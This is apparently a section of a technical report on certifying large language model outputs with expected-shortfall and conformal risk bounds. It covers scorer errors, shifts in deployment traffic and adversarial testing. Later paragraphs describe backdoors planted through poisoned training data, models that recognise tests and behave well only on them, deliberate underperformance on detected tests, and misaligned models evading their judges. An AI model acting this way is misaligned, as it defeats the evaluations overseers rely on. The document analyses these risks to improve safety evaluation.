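A valid limit can still be uninformative. When Zollo and colleagues applied the method to news summaries, typical losses were 0.80 to 0.85 on a scale that ends at 1, and the limits on the tail were close to 1. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) likewise finds that models with a lower average risk are easier to certify. In its tests on structured outputs, average risk fell from 49 percent for a 3-billion-parameter model to 36 percent for a 14-billion-parameter model. These errors are far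 more common than catastrophic outputs.

### Conformal Tail Risk Control

Chen and colleagues apply a limit on ES to the replies instead of the system prompt. For each calibration prompt, the model writes a set of candidate replies, which an automatic scorer and human raters both score. For each possible cutoff, they keep the candidates that the automatic scorer rates below it and record the worst human rating among them. They then choose the highest cutoff for which the upper limit on the ES of these worst ratings is acceptable at that cutoff and every lower one. In use, the model generates replies until one scores below the chosen cutoff.

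The guarantee is about human ratings, and it holds however poorly the automatic scorer agrees with them. A poor scorer requires a stricter cutoff, so the model has to discard more replies.

The main version of the method is guaranteed only as the number of prompts approaches infinity. It adds a multiple of the estimated standard error to the estimated ES, which is much less cautious than a DKW limit. As Romano and Wolf show, this can fail at any sample size, because some distribution has a harm so rare that most samples of that size miss it. The standard error then reflects only the milder losses. In the running example's clean sample, the tail losses are tied, so the standard error is zero and the upper limit is 1.0. These ties violate the theorem's assumption of a continuous loss, but spreading the ordinary losses slightly around 1 would barely raise the limit. Chen and colleagues also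 give two versions that are valid for finite samples, one using DKW and the other using Berk–Jones statistics, which give tighter limits at the extremes.

They tested all three on replies from LLaMA 2 7B to 10,000 prompts, using 60 percent of the prompts to set the cutoff and the rest to check it. At α = 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, every version kept ES below its target on the held-out prompts. The main version discarded the fewest replies, by a margin that grew as α shrank. These tail levels are similar to those in the RA-RLHF experiments, and even the smallest is ten times the 0.01 used in the running example.

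### When the scorer is wrong

Selecting the worst-scored outputs also selects the scorer's mistakes. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is harmful, and a yes/no scorer catches 90 percent of harmful replies but also flags 1 percent of harmless ones. About 1.1 percent of replies are then flagged, and only 8 percent of those are harmful. At α = 0.01 the measured ES is 1, although the true ES is 0.1. A developer who trains on this tail trains mostly on harmless replies.

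If a scorer's random errors average out to zero at each true loss, they can't make a model look safer than it is, provided the sample is large enough. ES is convex, so averaging out the noise can only lower it, which means the measured ES is at least the true ES. Systematic errors are more dangerous because they can hide harmful replies. If the scorer gives a harmful reply a loss of 0, that reply adds nothing to ES at any α, because a reweighting that makes it 100 times as likely still leaves its loss at 0.

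The chatbot experiment in *Prompt Risk Control* measures toxicity with Detoxify, which is given only the model's reply and scores it for qualities such as insults, obscenity and threats. In one example that Zollo and colleagues print, a user asks how to poison a large water supply, and the chatbot offers to help and asks what kind of poisoning the user has in mind. A scorer built to detect rude language could easily rate this polite offer as harmless. Angell and colleagues write that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could also produce harmful behaviour that evades its judge.

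An evaluator can use labelled examples to measure how often a scorer misses catastrophes. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) does this for judge models and gives an upper limit on the share of attacks that a judge wrongly allows. If the scorer is known to catch at least a share s of catastrophes, a clean sample limits p to 3/(sn) instead of 3/n. At s = 0.5, the upper limit on ES for 100,000 samples rises from 4.0 to 7.0. But the labelled examples have to represent the harms that matter, and people can only label kinds of harm they have thought of.

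Reading the highest-scored outputs reveals false alarms but not misses. To find misses, someone has to read a great many outputs that the scorer rated harmless. If a person reads 300 randomly chosen outputs and finds nothing wrong, the upper limit on the probability of an unnoticed catastrophe is 1 percent. At α = 0.01, such catastrophes could make up the whole tail, so the upper limit on ES is 1000.

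### When deployment differs from the test

An ES ceiling at α = 0.01 limits the average loss only for traffic in which no case is more than 100 times as common as in the test. A specialised product's traffic can easily exceed that ratio. If questions about hazardous chemicals make up one prompt in 100,000 in the test and one in ten at a chemical company, they are 10,000 times as common at the company.

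Even a smaller shift weakens the guarantee, because the guarantee limits the average loss after the shift but not the ES. If no case becomes more than k times as common, the ES in deployment at level α is at most the test ES at level α/k. A developer who wants an ES ceiling at α = 0.01 to hold after a tenfold shift must therefore meet it in testing at α = 0.001, where the running example's ES is 2.0 instead of 1.1.

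If the developer has a sample of real prompts, *Prompt Risk Control* can correct for differences between them and the test prompts without scoring replies to the real ones. A classifier trained to distinguish the two sets estimates how much more common each kind of prompt is in real use. The method then keeps a random selection of the scored test cases that resembles real traffic, and raises the limit to allow for errors in the classifier. Zollo and colleagues tried this with 40,000 scored replies to ordinary prompts and about 39,000 unscored prompts from people trying to provoke harm. The uncorrected upper limit on median toxicity was 0.00078, slightly below the actual value of 0.00083. The corrected limit of 0.015 was valid but about 19 times the actual value. The correction also discards test cases. If some prompts are 100 times as common in real use as in the test, it keeps only about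 one case in 100.

Reweighting can't account for prompts that the test could never have included. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) handles a mismatch between test and deployment prompts by assuming a limit on its size and adding that limit to the DKW margin ε. If one prompt in 1,000 were of an entirely new kind and all of these led to catastrophes, ES in the running example would be about 101, even if the model never had a catastrophe on familiar prompts. More testing on familiar prompts wouldn't reduce this number.

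Deliberate misuse is harder still, because attackers choose their prompts in response to the model's answers. Testers can imitate them, but Kaur points out that a failed attack is informative only if it would probably have succeeded against an unsafe model and not against a safe one. Suppose an attack campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. If the aim is to distinguish a harm rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000, one failed campaign is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts that produce no harmful output. If the campaign succeeds equally often against both kinds of model, its failure is not evidence of safety. A high success rate against other models therefore does not by itself show that an attack is a good test.

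Some inputs are practically impossible to find by sampling. Someone who tampers with the training data might teach a model to misbehave only after a secret sequence of ten random tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ such sequences, so no feasible number of random prompts would include the right one. The sequence also adds practically nothing to ES under ordinary traffic, even though anyone who knows it can trigger the harm at will. Evidence against such a trigger has to come from other sources, such as control over the training data or inspection of the model's internals.

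A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90 percent of test prompts and behaves well on those, only the other 10 percent are informative. In the running example, 100,000 clean samples then count as 10,000, and the upper limit on ES is 31. If the model recognises every test prompt, the sample sets no limit on its behaviour in real use. Kaur adds that combining several tests may not help, because the model can use the same strategy on all of them.

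Kaur cites earlier work showing that models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect. If a newer model misbehaves less often in tests than an older one but also recognises tests more often, part of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

### Questions to ask

- What does the loss measure, what is its maximum, and how often does the scorer miss serious harm?
- What is α, and does the tail consist of prompts, outputs or both?
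- How many independent prompts did the test include, and how many catastrophes did it find?
- Is d above the estimate only, or also above an upper confidence limit that is valid for this sample size?
- Did the developer choose the model or its settings on the same sample?
- How far can real traffic differ from the test, and who might be trying to cause harm?
- Could the model tell that it was being tested?

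Chen and colleagues' result at α = 0.1 is one such claim, with ES targets between 0.15 and 0.35. The loss is a toxicity score with a maximum of 1. The experiment used the original Detoxify model in place of human raters, and a version retrained on a biased selection of comments as the automatic scorer. The result therefore shows that the method can correct one scorer to match another, but not that either scorer detects serious harm.

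The statistical evidence is good for harms of this kind. Each item in the tail is a prompt with its worst reply that passed the cutoff. The 6,000 calibration prompts give an effective tail sample of 600. Replies worse than any in the sample have a probability of at most about 0.0005. Since the loss can't exceed 1, they can add at most 0.005 to ES. The main version's guarantee is only asymptotic, but the check on 4,000 separate prompts supports it.

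The guarantee on average toxicity holds for any traffic in which no prompt is more than ten times as common as in the test. The test prompts came from a public set designed to study toxic text, so the guarantee may exclude many ordinary uses and most attacks. Test detection is a minor concern because of the model's age and size and because it was only continuing text.

The result provides almost no evidence about whether the model produces catastrophic outputs. A reply with probability one in a million and the maximum loss of 1 would add only 0.00001 to ES at α = 0.1, so the model could meet every target with or without that reply.
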